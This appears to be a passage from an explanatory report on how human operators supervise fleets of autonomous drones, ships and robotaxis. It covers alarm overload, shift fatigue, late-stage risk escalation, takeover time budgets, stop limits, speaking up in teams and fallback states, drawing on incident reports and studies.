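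A fixed screen layout is simpler. In *Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries*, Yang (2026) put the whole fleet on one screen, where the operator can see which ferry needs attention first. A second screen shows the chosen event, the software's recommendation and the possible responses. Smaller screens show each ferry but accept no commands, so the operator can't send a command from the wrong one. Two people from the ferry project reviewed the prototype and could understand its overall logic, but nobody has tested whether it helps operators perform better.

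### Alarms

The alarm at Nogales made the same sound for every fault, so the crew knew something was wrong but not what. Distinct sounds would be an easy improvement, but in a centre with many machines, the number of alarms can be a bigger problem than their sound.

Suppose a drone gives one false alarm in every 50 flying hours and one real alarm in every 5,000. A person supervising one drone full-time hears a false alarm about once a week. With 100 drones in the air, the operator hears two false alarms an hour and a real one every 50 hours. An operator who ignored every alarm would be right about 99% of the time. Reducing the false alarms would help more than telling the operator to take alarms seriously. It would also help to rank the remaining alarms by how soon someone must act and combine those with a common cause, so that one network failure produces one alarm instead of 100.

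Even useful warnings can take up too much attention. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's software highlighted periods in the next 15 minutes when several drones would need the operator at once. It also suggested schedule changes, but following them sometimes created new clashes. The three people with this version spent their spare moments trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones. In busy sessions, their queues of waiting drones were about as long as those of people who had only a plain text table. People with the same timeline but no warnings or advice seemed to have shorter queues, although the difference could be chance in groups this small.

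This is the best example here of extra on-screen information adding to the work it was meant to reduce. Software that warns of rising mission risk could have the same effect if operators can keep adjusting the plan to lower the risk score.

### Putting the question

In remote assistance, operators need the machine's software to word its requests clearly. The question in Austin, "is this a school bus with active signals?", combined two questions, so a "No" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. If these were separate questions, a car could take precautions near any school bus, regardless of the agent's answer about the signals. Nobody has shown that the wording caused the error, but splitting the question would take little effort, as would adding "I can't tell" as a possible answer.

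Designers also have to decide whether the agent sees the machine's own answer first. At May Mobility, agents can suggest driving choices or approve ones the vehicle proposes, according to its letter in the same collection as Aurora's. Approving a proposal is probably quicker than working one out, so an agent can serve more vehicles. But people tend to accept a computer's wrong answers, as they did in the experiment on low-confidence questions. Where a mistake would be dangerous, a company could use the alternative from that experiment, which was to hide the machine's answer and split the question into smaller parts.

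Finally, the machine needs a default action for when nobody answers. In the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the drones armed and fired their weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. This version had the smallest loss of predicted capacity, 36%, but an operator who was looking elsewhere had in effect approved the strike. Under Aurora's safety requirements, a truck must instead stay safe if no specialist responds, for example by pulling off the motorway. Treating silence as permission lets one person supervise more machines only because the machines act without waiting for that person's judgement.

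### Dividing the work

ASSURE recommends more than one kind of supervisor. The ordinary supervisor watches drones on routine flights and hands any drone in trouble to an unexpected-event supervisor, who covers a much larger region. In the model, handing over a drone with a lost link added only slightly to the ordinary supervisor's workload, while dealing with it personally added more. A watch supervisor looks out for distracted colleagues, since people don't always realise their attention has drifted.

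That result was almost guaranteed, because the model left out the person who received the problem. Industry experts told ASSURE to expect about one unexpected event per drone per week, most of which the drone would resolve itself. A company with 1,000 drones would then have about 140 events a day. If a person had to spend five minutes on each, the work would fill a twelve-hour day with no breaks. Like the agent in Austin, a specialist also starts without having watched the flight. The arrangement still seems sensible because it leaves someone watching the other drones, but the company needs enough specialists to handle unusually busy days.

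Zhang and colleagues describe a similar choice for ships. A backup operator can follow the navigation data throughout and decide when to take over, or an operator can stay on standby until the system sends a request for help. Standby is cheaper because one person can cover more ships, but it gives that person less chance to understand the situation before taking control.

### Shifts and breaks

In ASSURE's model, the length of shifts and breaks had no significant effect on workload. This gives employers little reassurance about long shifts, because the basic model did not let the supervisor's performance decline over time. The researchers also tried a fatigue model based on hours of sleep. Lack of sleep had little effect on workload, but it made activities in the fire-lighting task take longer.

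Studies of people have had mixed results. Saghafian and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which 32 people practised taking over and handing back simulated autonomous ships. Longer monitoring made them more bored but hardly affected their performance. They performed worse when they had several ships, little time to react or no decision support. In another experiment, one operator managed two ships, and both performance and workload varied with the time of day. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) cites research on drone operators whose situation awareness fell when they became mentally tired on long missions with few breaks.

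These findings suggest that employers should pay attention to night work and breaks as well as total hours. Aurora's specialists work twelve-hour shifts, alternating between four-day and three-day weeks. The company trains them to manage fatigue, offers them time off for it, and forbids retaliation against anyone who reports being tired. It also limits phones and irrelevant conversation in the workspace. These measures are reasonable, but Aurora hasn't published results showing whether its staff are as accurate late in a shift as they are early on.

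A break is also of little use if the operator still has a dozen machines in flight. In ASSURE's model, the supervisor received only drones that could finish their deliveries in time during the last 20 minutes before a break, so none were left when it began. A delivery company could easily copy this, but it wouldn't work for a ship in mid-ocean, where the operator has to hand over to somebody else.

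### What design can fix, and what training can

If ten drones each need two minutes of help at once, the last one will have to wait, however well trained the operator is. Training also can't help operators see a reading that isn't on the screen, or make false alarms worth investigating. Participants in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment trained for 90 to 120 minutes and had to pass a practice mission with no more than two planning or targeting mistakes. They still lost more time to problems they hadn't noticed than to anything else.

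Some faults in the automation have to be repaired, because training or a better screen won't fix them. ASSURE's researchers listed 78 possible causes of bad decisions by a drone supervisor, 18 of which involved the automation. Four of those were hardware or software failures. The other 14 came from people trusting or understanding the automation wrongly, and for these the researchers suggested either training or a more transparent design. The list doesn't show how often each cause occurs.

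Training is still necessary when the right response depends on judgement. Saghafian and colleagues describe a survey of 69 Swedish maritime pilots, the local experts who guide ships through difficult waters. Many used and valued a tool that predicts a ship's course, but they had often taught themselves to use it, and they struggled to recognise when a sensor was wrong. A better display could show how uncertain the prediction is, but the pilot would still need to know how to recognise a faulty sensor and respond to it.

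Training can also affect fan-out. Designers determine how long a machine can run alone, but operators learn from experience how long they can leave it. According to *Fan-Out Revisited*, the further the operator's estimate is from the machine's real ability, the further the team falls short of its potential. Operators waste time checking a drone they trust too little and return too late to one they trust too much. Practice with that particular drone, including its failures, should improve the estimate.

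When one of its specialists makes a mistake, Aurora investigates how it happened and may change its software or procedures. This is better than retraining everyone who makes a mistake. If several trained people make the same mistake on the same screen, the company should probably change the screen, though more practice may be enough if only one person makes it.

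## Why does risk often rise when little time is left to act?

An operator with clear screens and a manageable number of machines can still learn of a danger too late. A working name for this pattern is late-stage risk escalation, in which danger grows or becomes apparent only when few options and little time remain. On United Flight 173, which ran out of fuel near Portland, the danger had been growing for an hour before the crew saw how serious it was. In other cases, the danger stays small until near the end and then grows fast.

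"Risk escalation" has no settled technical meaning. The process safety glossary of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines it as a management rule under which larger risks need approval from more senior people. The nearest established idea comes from Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*. They observed that as a problem spreads through a system, the people dealing with it have more to monitor, more to work out and more colleagues to inform.

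Woods and Patterson's main example is a space shuttle launch in which a controller noticed an unexpected drop in hydraulic fluid. A quick calculation showed that the leak was too slow to require an abort. But the team then had to brief the flight director, change the order in which the crew would shut down the power units, and meet the engineers to discuss a planned docking and the return to Earth. Woods and Patterson were describing how much work a problem creates, while late-stage risk escalation concerns how much time is left. The two problems are worse in combination because the work tends to peak just as time runs out.

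A sudden failure gives the operator no earlier warning to miss. In March 2025 a Tekever AR3 drone on a training flight at Aberporth, in Wales, had been flying for 19 minutes in good weather when it pitched down, banked sharply and hit the ground. According to the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigators, the manufacturer thought the most likely cause was a failed servo, one of the small motors that move the control surfaces. Closer attention from the pilot would not have helped much. But whether a failure comes without warning depends on what the drone measures. If a drone compared each servo's actual position with its commanded position, a worn servo might show up several flights before it failed.

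Three causes of delay recur when a problem shows early signs. Automation compensates for the growing problem until it can no longer do so, people continue with a plan after the facts have changed, and teams or managers are slow to raise or accept a concern. Complacency and a missing mental picture, discussed earlier, can make any of these worse.

### The automation copes until it can't

In an invented example, a drone is hovering 600 metres downwind of its landing site. Its top airspeed is 15 metres a second, and the wind is blowing at 10 metres a second and rising by 1 metre a second every five minutes. The autopilot tilts the drone further into the wind and uses more power, so its position on the map doesn't change for 25 minutes. Then the wind passes 15 metres a second and the drone begins to drift away.

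The operator has much less time than the map suggests. The drone has to fly home against a rising wind, which reaches 13 metres a second by the 15th minute, the latest it can leave. If it leaves then, it starts at 2 metres a second over the ground and slows to a stop over the next ten minutes, just covering the 600 metres home. If the operator waits one more minute, it won't get there. Yet the map shows no movement during the last ten minutes, when the flight home is already impossible. The operator could have seen the problem from the start in the drone's tilt and power use, but only if those readings were on the screen and the operator was looking at them.

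Something similar happened in Brixton, London, in January 2018 (AAIB, 2019). After take-off, a small Skyranger drone met winds above the manufacturer's limit and could no longer hold its position. The position warning and the drone's automatic attempt to return home then triggered a software error, which commanded it to land in the wrong place. The drone had drifted over a five-storey building, which probably blocked the radio signal, so the operator lost contact as it came down, and it hit a tree. The software error contributed to the crash along with the wind, but the automatic return began only after the drone could no longer hold its position, when returning was hardest.

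Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, call this decompensation, in which a system uses up its capacity to adapt as disturbances mount. From outside, a system with plenty of that capacity left can look the same as one with almost none.

Airliners have the same problem. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, a seminar presentation (Woods, 2025), lists findings from a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. When one automated system compensates for another's misbehaviour, the aircraft can end up in an unusual state that is even harder for the crew to recover from. Transfers of control can also be "bumpy, large, and late" when the automation's settings are difficult to change. The re-analysis covered only flights on which something had gone wrong, so it can't show how often automation compensates for a problem without harm. That is presumably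 what happens most of the time, and it is why airlines want the automation.

### Carrying on with the plan

Plan continuation means going on with a plan after the facts that justified it have changed, and it can happen without stubbornness. The US Department of the Interior's *Preventing Channelized Attention* (2025) describes a drone that repeatedly lost its link while returning from a fire reconnaissance flight. The pilot concentrated on fixing the link, which was reasonable. When the link returned, the drone was gradually descending, and the urgent task was now to make it climb. The pilot kept troubleshooting, the link failed again, and the drone hit the ground.

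The last easy chance to prevent this crash came while the pilot had control again, when a single command to climb would probably have been enough. The pilot could have seen the descent from the drone's camera and flight data, but didn't use them. The Department calls this channelized attention, which means focusing on one task at the expense of everything else. It can cause plan continuation, since someone absorbed in a task may not notice that the reason for doing it has gone.

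Past success also contributes to the risk. Woods and Branlat describe organisations that get stuck in outdated behaviour because they rely too heavily on what worked before. A pilot who has just restored a link has fresh evidence that troubleshooting works. Stopping also has a definite drawback, such as an unfinished survey or another circuit of the airport, while carrying on may have none.

Sometimes no single change is big enough to prompt a new decision. CHIRP, a confidential reporting programme for people who work in shipping, describes an example in *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number of yachts*. An uncrewed vessel left a fuelling jetty with a support boat, and the two were soon surrounded by sailing boats coming into the harbour, with no room to manoeuvre safely. Waiting at the jetty would have caused a short delay, but once they were among the yachts,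 stopping was no longer obviously safe. CHIRP suggests that the crews may have underestimated the risk because departures were routine, and notes that people in some ports commonly set off into busy traffic.

This explanation is easy to overstate because accident reports cover the occasions when carrying on was a mistake. Most people who stick to a plan are right to do so, and a pilot who abandoned every flight after a brief loss of signal would get very little done.

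### Concerns that managers don't accept

CHIRP's *Unmanned survey vessel (USV) capsizes*, first published in its summer bulletin *MFB 80* (2025), describes how the marine team, who knew most about the danger, raised concerns about worsening weather. Management extended the mission anyway, under commercial pressure, taking the vessel beyond its planned limits. It capsized in a busy stretch of water on its way back to port.

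The decision to extend the mission was the last point at which anyone could have prevented this with little loss. Ending on time would have meant giving up some survey work. After the extension, the vessel had to come home through the weather or stay out in it. It also had fewer ways to recover because it was uncrewed. CHIRP notes that under a recent IMO decision, state-funded rescue services don't have to retrieve uncrewed vessels, and that a damaged one can be dangerous to approach because it may have moving parts or live electrics.

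CHIRP adds that the operations team understood the risk but the commercial team did not. As at Portland, somebody had raised the concern, but the decision didn't change. A mariner knows what a forecast of three-metre waves means, while a manager may see it as another reason the job is running late.

The decision to extend the mission can be criticised without hindsight, because the limits and the marine team's objection both came before the capsize. Decisions that lead to a capsize tend to look reckless afterwards, but a manager who had extended ten earlier missions in doubtful weather without losing a vessel might have felt entitled to extend another. How bad the decision was remains uncertain, because CHIRP removes details that could identify people, and the published account doesn't include wind speeds, figures for the limits or an explanation from the managers.

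CHIRP also asks whether the decision-makers accepted more risk because nobody was on board. That may be so, but managers also overrule crews whose lives are at stake. IMCA's *High potential incident*, a safety notice from the marine contractors' association, describes a small boat working on a seismic survey close to shore. The weather worsened within minutes and the coxswain recommended running for shelter, but managers on the offshore vessel overruled the recommendation. The boat's towed equipment then caught on the seabed and held the stern to the weather, and the boat capsized with four people aboard. Nobody was hurt, though two were not wearing lifejackets. Commercial pressure and rank can explain both cases without any effect of distance.

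### Working out a time budget

The time budget is the time between the first usable warning and the last moment when action still works. Suppose two ships approach each other at a combined speed of 24 knots, or 0.4 nautical miles a minute, and one of them must begin its turn by the time they are 2 miles apart. These figures are illustrative, and real ones depend on the ships, the angle of approach and the surrounding water.

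time budget = (distance at the warning − 2 miles) / 0.4 miles a minute

An operator who needs 4 minutes to understand the scene would then be in the following position.

| Distance at the warning | Time budget | Left after understanding the scene |
|---|---|---|
| 6 miles | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 4 miles | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| 3.6 miles | 4 minutes | Nothing |
| 3 miles | 2.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes too few |

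Halving the warning distance from 6 miles to 3 cuts the time available to act by three-quarters, because the operator can't use the last 2 miles in either case. Hesitation has the same effect as a late warning. If the alert comes at 6 miles but the operator waits seven and a half minutes for a manager to approve a change of course, the ships are 3 miles apart when the answer arrives. The operator will probably understand the scene by then, but has only two and a half minutes left to choose a turn and start it.

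The 4 minutes is the least reliable figure in the example because people vary so much. Car drivers are the best-studied group. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on drivers who take over from automation. It cites an earlier analysis in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers respond fairly quickly and a minority take far longer, so a time budget based on the average will give the slower ones too little time.

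Drivers also tend to take longer to take over when they have more time, so takeover time isn't a fixed property of a person. Liang and colleagues measure it only up to the first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake, which a driver can make before understanding much of the situation. By this measure, a ship's operator who turns the wrong way within seconds would also have a short takeover time.

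There is less evidence for vessels. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites early experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which takeovers could be expected to take more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. It also reports that the simulator experiment described earlier, from *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), gave people as little as 20 seconds or as much as 60 to respond. Both figures are far below 4 minutes, but an exercise that starts with the operator seated at the console and expecting a problem leaves out much of what takes time at sea.

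### What ships' masters remember

In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (September 2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues used an online questionnaire to ask ships' masters about times when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. A master who has been resting in a cabin is in a similar position to the operator of an autonomous ship, because the vessel has been running without them and they now have to find out what is wrong and take over.

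Forty-seven masters replied, and 38 of them had been called to the bridge in an emergency. The table shows their average answers about two particular calls.

| | Time to reach the bridge and understand the situation | Time budget |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful call | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

On average, the masters had about five minutes left to act even in the most stressful case, but the averages don't show how many had no time left. When asked how long they generally needed, some said up to 10 minutes in an emergency and up to 30 for routine calls. Nine said they needed five minutes, in which a ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 miles. A master who took 10 minutes would use up all the available time in the two-ship example, even with the warning at 6 miles.

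More experienced masters didn't report being any faster. They also rated collision avoidance the most stressful reason for a call, although they must have dealt with it many times. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that junior officers had called them too late. That would be a good example of a team delaying a concern, but the late calls are inferred from the stress ratings.

The survey can show that experienced mariners think of a takeover in minutes and that their answers vary widely, but not how long a remote operator needs. Nobody timed these events. The masters were recalling them, and they judged how long they had had when they already knew how things had turned out. The researchers also don't know how many people saw the invitation and ignored it, and 47 masters is a tiny share of the profession.

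The times include the master's walk to the bridge, which an operator already at a console doesn't have to make. But a master also gets a briefing from the officer who called. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters rated that handover as effective, while only 18 rated the bridge alarms as effective. An operator taking over an uncrewed ship may start with only the alarms and displays, so it is unclear whether 3 minutes is too long or too short for a remote centre.

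### Six seconds at Aberporth

On 13 June 2018 a military crew was training with a Watchkeeper surveillance drone at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues reconstructed what happened from the official accident report, with help from four experts who had 18 to 40 years' experience. The pilot in charge decided to land early because the crosswind was gusting up to 15 knots. He told the second pilot that he didn't intend to abort the landing manually. Shortly before touchdown, the second pilot turned the camera to face backwards, the normal way to protect the lens.

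The drone drifted off the centreline. Air traffic control reported that it had touched down further along the runway than planned. The drone's automatic landing system didn't register contact with the ground, so it aborted the landing and began to climb for another attempt. The crew saw grass on the video and concluded that the drone had landed on it. About four seconds after the system had aborted, the pilot tried to abort manually (another passage in the paper says two seconds). Two seconds later he cut the engine while the drone was 40 feet up, and the drone glided across a road into a tree.

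If the crew had done nothing, the drone would have completed its climb and could have made another approach, according to the official report quoted in BBC News' *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals*. The last easy way to prevent the crash was to leave the engine running, and the crew had about six seconds to realise that. In this case, the automation had handled the problem without prompting the crew to intervene. The danger came from a fast response based on a misunderstanding of the situation. More time might have prevented that response, but a faster pilot would not have. Woods and Patterson also note that reacting too quickly can make an incident worse.

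The official report identified the engine cut as the cause of the accident. The cut did bring the drone down, but that doesn't explain why a trained pilot made it. Lynch and colleagues tried to describe the scene as the crew saw it. Drones had drifted off the centreline at this airport before, so the drift wasn't alarming. Air traffic control had said that the drone was down, and the grass in the picture looked still. The crew also knew from earlier trials that a Watchkeeper slows much faster on grass than on a runway, and that they would need to cut the engine quickly. If the drone had been where they thought it was, cutting the engine would have been correct.

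A different display showed the drone's height, its rate of climb and an alert that the landing system had aborted. The alert was easy to miss, and the crew were looking at the video. Lynch and colleagues compared what happened with what should have happened and found that the main difference was where the pilots were looking. The comparison is careful, but it benefits from hindsight. Anyone drawing up the ideal version already knows which screen mattered, while the crew had to decide that during the landing.

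Some of the reconstruction is also guesswork. Lynch and colleagues say only that the briefing may have mentioned earlier drifts. The Ministry of Defence (2019) removed passages from the official report before releasing it, to protect relations with allies and a contractor's commercial interests, so the public can't check everything. Lynch and colleagues criticise the display and suggest adding a sound to the alert, even though three of the paper's five authors had posts at Thales, which supplied the Watchkeeper, and could have had a reason to be lenient about the equipment.

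Five people were in the control station, including an instructor and a spare pilot. When the pilot announced that he was going to abort and cut the engine, the spare pilot immediately said "engine cut" too. A colleague can correct such a mistake only after noticing something the others have missed, and here the crew seem to have misread the situation in the same way.

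## How can operators and teams act earlier?

Acting earlier is different from reacting faster. The Watchkeeper crew at Aberporth reacted within seconds by cutting the engine, but the drone could have made another approach if they had left it running. The most promising measures have people decide while they still have time to think, or before the mission starts.

### Limits written before departure

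A stop limit is a reading at which the operator must end or change the mission. The team agrees on it before anyone has a reason to argue for carrying on. The invented drone from the earlier example is hovering 600 metres downwind of home. Its top airspeed is 15 metres a second, so it can barely get back once the rising wind reaches 13. If it turns back when the wind reaches 12, it starts home at 3 metres a second over the ground and arrives in just under four minutes, even though the wind keeps rising. With a written limit of 12, the operator doesn't have to work this out during the flight.

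Air-ambulance pilots in the United States have a well-developed rule for acting early. Their professional association, NEMSPA (2009), published a one-page sheet on what it calls an enroute decision point. In its sample limits, a helicopter reaches that point when it has slowed to 30 knots below cruising speed, or has descended to 300 feet above the ground by day or 500 by night. The pilot must then do something other than continue on the same course, such as land, turn around or switch to flying on instruments.

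Speed and height are useful readings because they show when a pilot is already compensating for the weather. According to NEMSPA, pilots who meet worsening visibility often slow down and descend to keep the ground in sight, which uses up their safety margin. For a remote operator, the equivalent readings would be the power a drone needs to hold its position, or the amount of rudder an autopilot applies to keep a ship on course.

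The case for stop limits rests more on reasoning than on evidence. NEMSPA points out that 47% of air-ambulance helicopter accidents happened in cruise flight and that 63% of those were fatal, but these figures don't measure the effect of stop limits. In 2015 AOPA, the American private pilots' association, reported that NEMSPA was about to try the procedure in simulators and refine it, so its value was still uncertain six years after the sheet appeared.

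Similarly, under IMO's voluntary code, each autonomous ship should have a written operational envelope that covers weather, traffic, connectivity and the ship's limitations. Its automated systems should also be able to detect when they are outside the conditions they were designed for.

### Plans, and the authority to use them

A limit helps only if people know what to do when they reach it. IMO's code also calls for contingency plans that cover emergencies spread over several locations, with resources ready on the ship and ashore. A useful briefing covers who will call the rescue services, where the machine will go, and what it will do if the link fails. The Nogales crew's confusion about the lost-link route shows why someone should read the lost-link plan aloud before every flight.

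Plans can't cover everything, so there is good reason to settle roles and resources in advance and leave some of the detailed steps open. Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022), in *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems*, make an argument that supports this advice. They argue that if an autonomous ship can't even reach a safe state, its engineers must have overlooked the hazard or misunderstood its consequences. That is a little too strong, because a designer may knowingly leave a rare and difficult case to a person.

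Someone also needs the authority to stop an operation. Under IMO's code, the master's authority still overrides the company's wishes, and IMO stresses that the master stays responsible even when ashore. The code covers only cargo ships, so a company with small survey boats would have to write its own rule. Crowell & Moring explain that the proposed American drone rules would make an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety, security and compliance. The supervisor is an obvious choice to hold the authority to stop, unless the company also judges them on how many parcels arrive on time.

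A workable rule would let anyone on watch stop the mission but let only the person responsible for safety restart it. Commercial staff could ask for an explanation once the machine was safe. The survey vessel capsized after managers extended its mission. There were limits in place and the marine team objected, but the managers could overrule both. One case isn't enough to tell how often such a rule would prevent an accident, but it does show that limits offer little protection if a manager can waive them during a mission.

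### Decision points during the mission

Danger can also grow while conditions are still just within a limit. Flight Safety Foundation's *EMS Helicopter LOFT Study Shows Experience Influences Pilot Performance* (1996) opens with an air-ambulance pilot following a dimly lit road at night, 800 feet above the ground. The lights flicker because of low cloud, so he descends to 600 feet, sees the road again and decides to continue. Soon the lights flicker again, and he begins to turn back. At 600 feet he is still above NEMSPA's sample night limit of 500 feet, so that limit alone would not have forced a decision.

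A scheduled decision point fills this gap because it comes at a fixed time or place, whatever the readings. The operator says how much time is left, what has changed since the last check and why it is still right to continue. If nobody can give a good reason, the machine turns back. The person who wants to continue therefore has to make the case, rather than the person who wants to stop, as is normal. If the crew of United Flight 173 had held a check every ten minutes, they would have stated the remaining fuel about six times before it ran out.

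This proposal has had little direct testing, and it could easily become a routine in which everybody says "still fine". Asking for a number, such as the minutes of battery beyond those needed for the trip home, makes it harder to answer automatically.

The same planning can let operators take over earlier. *What factors may influence decision-making* (2022), a review of research on people working with uncrewed vehicles, warns that operators may have only a short time to take control. If a ship is due to enter a busy harbour at 3 p.m., a navigator can take over at 2.30 and learn the traffic before the ship arrives, instead of waiting for an alert from the software and perhaps having to learn it in the harbour entrance. Early handover works only for difficulties that people can foresee, such as most harbour entries and some bad weather.

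### Alerts that show how long is left

An alert is more useful if it gives the time left to act. For example, "must turn back within 6 minutes" spares the operator the calculation that "Battery 31%" requires. Because the software has to estimate the wind and the route home, it should show the shorter end of the likely range of times. IMO's code supports this kind of early warning by including alerts for when a critical system "is about to exceed" its design conditions. It also calls for no more than one alert per situation where practicable.

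Limiting the number of alerts matters. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, observed a five-day Norwegian military course on which operators managed up to three drones. Automatic messages such as "new detection" worked well but sometimes overwhelmed the operators, who then missed cues or responded late. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, but alerts became a problem even with so few drones.

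NASA has tested an assistant that gives operators some help in acting earlier. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots each supervise four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. The assistant showed a mission risk score from 0 to 100, a small graph of the past four minutes, and a chat message whenever the score changed. Pilots could type "why" to get the reasons. Once the score reached 50, the assistant recommended a response, such as sending a drone back to base, and preselected it on the screen for the pilot to use.

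Each pilot flew four trials of about 15 minutes, two with the assistant and two without. In one type of trial, a single drone's battery began to drain unusually fast. In the other, worsening weather affected all four drones.

| Event | Pilots who acted without the assistant | Pilots who acted with it |
|---|---|---|
| One battery draining fast | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Worsening weather | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

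In the weather trials, pilots took an average of 34 seconds to respond with the assistant and 67 seconds without it. The 67-second average includes only the five unassisted pilots who responded, so it makes the unassisted group look faster than it was.

Dulchinos and colleagues call the study exploratory and report no significant difference in performance, but the counts in the table are stronger evidence of a difference than this implies. Eight pilots dealt with the battery only when they had the assistant, and no pilot did so only without it. If the assistant made no difference, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. The weather result is weaker evidence, since a split like that would occur in about one in sixteen.

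The pilots' workload, trust and situation awareness ratings were also nearly the same in both conditions. Pilots rated their awareness at 27.3 out of 46 with the assistant and 27.4 without it, although most of them missed a failing battery when they worked without it. People can't mark themselves down for something they never noticed, so a centre shouldn't use such ratings to decide whether its operators need help.

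The hardest question is whether these tools would still help if they made mistakes. The experiment couldn't answer it, because the researchers scripted the risk scores and the assistant was never wrong. Half of the pilots used the assistant's recommendation without previewing it. That saved time here, but following a bad recommendation this way would be the commission error described earlier. Pilots also can't tell from a score of 60 whether they have two minutes left or twenty. They had only four drones and one event at a time, so the benefit could be larger or smaller in a busier operation.

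### Saying that something is wrong

Sometimes a person has a doubt before any limit or alert applies. Crew resource management teaches assertiveness, and a set of agreed phrases makes it easier to use under pressure. The wording can become firmer as time runs out. For a survey vessel in rising waves, it might go like this:

| Time left | What to say |
|---|---|
| Plenty | "Waves are 1.2 metres and our limit is 1.3." |
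| Enough to discuss it | "I'm worried about the trip home. How are you deciding when to turn?" |
| A few minutes | "We need to turn back now." |
| Almost none | "Stop. I'm sending it home." |

A person who notices the danger with only a minute left should start with the last row, because working through the earlier rows would take up that minute.

Researchers use a comparable scale to score how people challenge a senior colleague. *Investigating voice in action teams* (Krenz and Burtscher, 2020) describes its five levels, which run from silence to a stated concern combined with a question. In the paper's example, a clinician mentions the risk of a procedure on a patient with a low platelet count and asks, "How do you decide how to proceed?" The question invites an explanation without withdrawing the concern, but it suits an operating theatre better than an emergency in which a drone will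 run out of battery within seconds.

People often don't speak up. Krenz and Burtscher reviewed 26 studies of speaking up in teams that do urgent, dangerous work, and cite hierarchy and the fear of punishment or rejection by someone senior as common barriers. Half of the studies relied on self-reports, which are a poor guide because people may misjudge how they would behave in an embarrassing situation. A manager will learn more about whether staff would challenge a bad order by giving one in a simulator than by sending out a questionnaire.

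The review also found that researchers had paid little attention to the listener. In the 1977 Tenerife collision, which killed 583 people, a flight engineer asked whether the runway was clear and the captain took off anyway. Krenz and Burtscher point out that the captain's response was also inadequate, though people usually focus on the engineer's lack of assertiveness. Supervisors therefore need practice too, for instance in repeating the concern and replying with a decision. It is uncertain how far the findings apply to remote crews, because 22 of the 26 studies were in healthcare and the review mainly examined how researchers measure speaking up.

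When an operator gets no useful answer, the procedure should name someone else to contact, the channel to use and how long to wait. For example, an operator might call the duty supervisor, wait one minute, and then put the machine into its fallback state without permission. On the Norwegian course, operators sometimes couldn't tell whether a message was an order or a colleague's suggestion, particularly when they were swapping roles, and tasks were late as a result. Starting each message with "order" or "suggestion" would make the difference clear.

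### When stopping is dangerous

If people don't act in time, the machine needs a fallback state that it can reach on its own. Stensrud and colleagues, who work for the institute that runs the drone programme, report that the drones' fallback procedures on the Norwegian course worked reliably when the link failed or the battery ran low. Operators were less sure whether a drone would carry on with its previous task, so they still had to guess.

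A car's usual fallback is to stop, which can create a new danger. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis froze in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, as Gioino (2026) reported for Fortune. Police blamed a "system failure" and said that nobody was hurt and that passengers could get out, but Reuters quoted a traffic officer who said some had hesitated. Getting out on an elevated road with moving traffic can be dangerous. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, also mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. These accounts don't establish whether the cars had entered a planned fallback or had failed, but passengers faced the same problem either way.

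A fallback state therefore has to suit the place. A car on a bridge might do better to continue slowly to the next exit, if its steering and sensors still work. Under IMO's code, designers should show that a ship's fallback state won't make things worse, and provide several independent ones if the risk assessment calls for them. The code also includes an alarm for a ship that can't reach any of its fallback states. Abnormal conditions that affect more than one ship should also trigger an alarm. A similar alarm would have been appropriate in Wuhan, where the number of stopped cars was a large part of the problem.

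Some bad stops are avoidable because the problem develops slowly. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge in San Francisco's holiday gridlock and blocked traffic. A battery drains fairly predictably even when traffic isn't moving, so a car could leave for a charger while it still had enough power for a trip three times as long as usual. Another Waymo car caught fire over the same holiday after driving over a lit firework, and no decision point would have given an operator much time to act.

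### Two ferry studies

Emergency drills on a passenger ferry show that work remains after the machine has stopped. Researchers in Sweden ran the drills on MF Estelle, an automated ferry that carries up to 24 people on a 700-metre canal route in Stockholm. The ferry normally has one operator on board and no remote operation centre, so the researchers improvised a centre by covering the bridge windows and leaving the operator with cameras, a chart and the thruster controls.

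Bram, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios*, began with three drills involving three mariners and a life vest that stood in for a person in the water. In two drills, one mariner worked alone on board, running between the bridge and the rescue gate while the vest drifted away. In the third, a simulated remote operator steered while a colleague stayed at the gate. The colleague could start preparing the rescue equipment as soon as the two were in contact, whereas the mariners working alone started only when the ferry was close to the vest.

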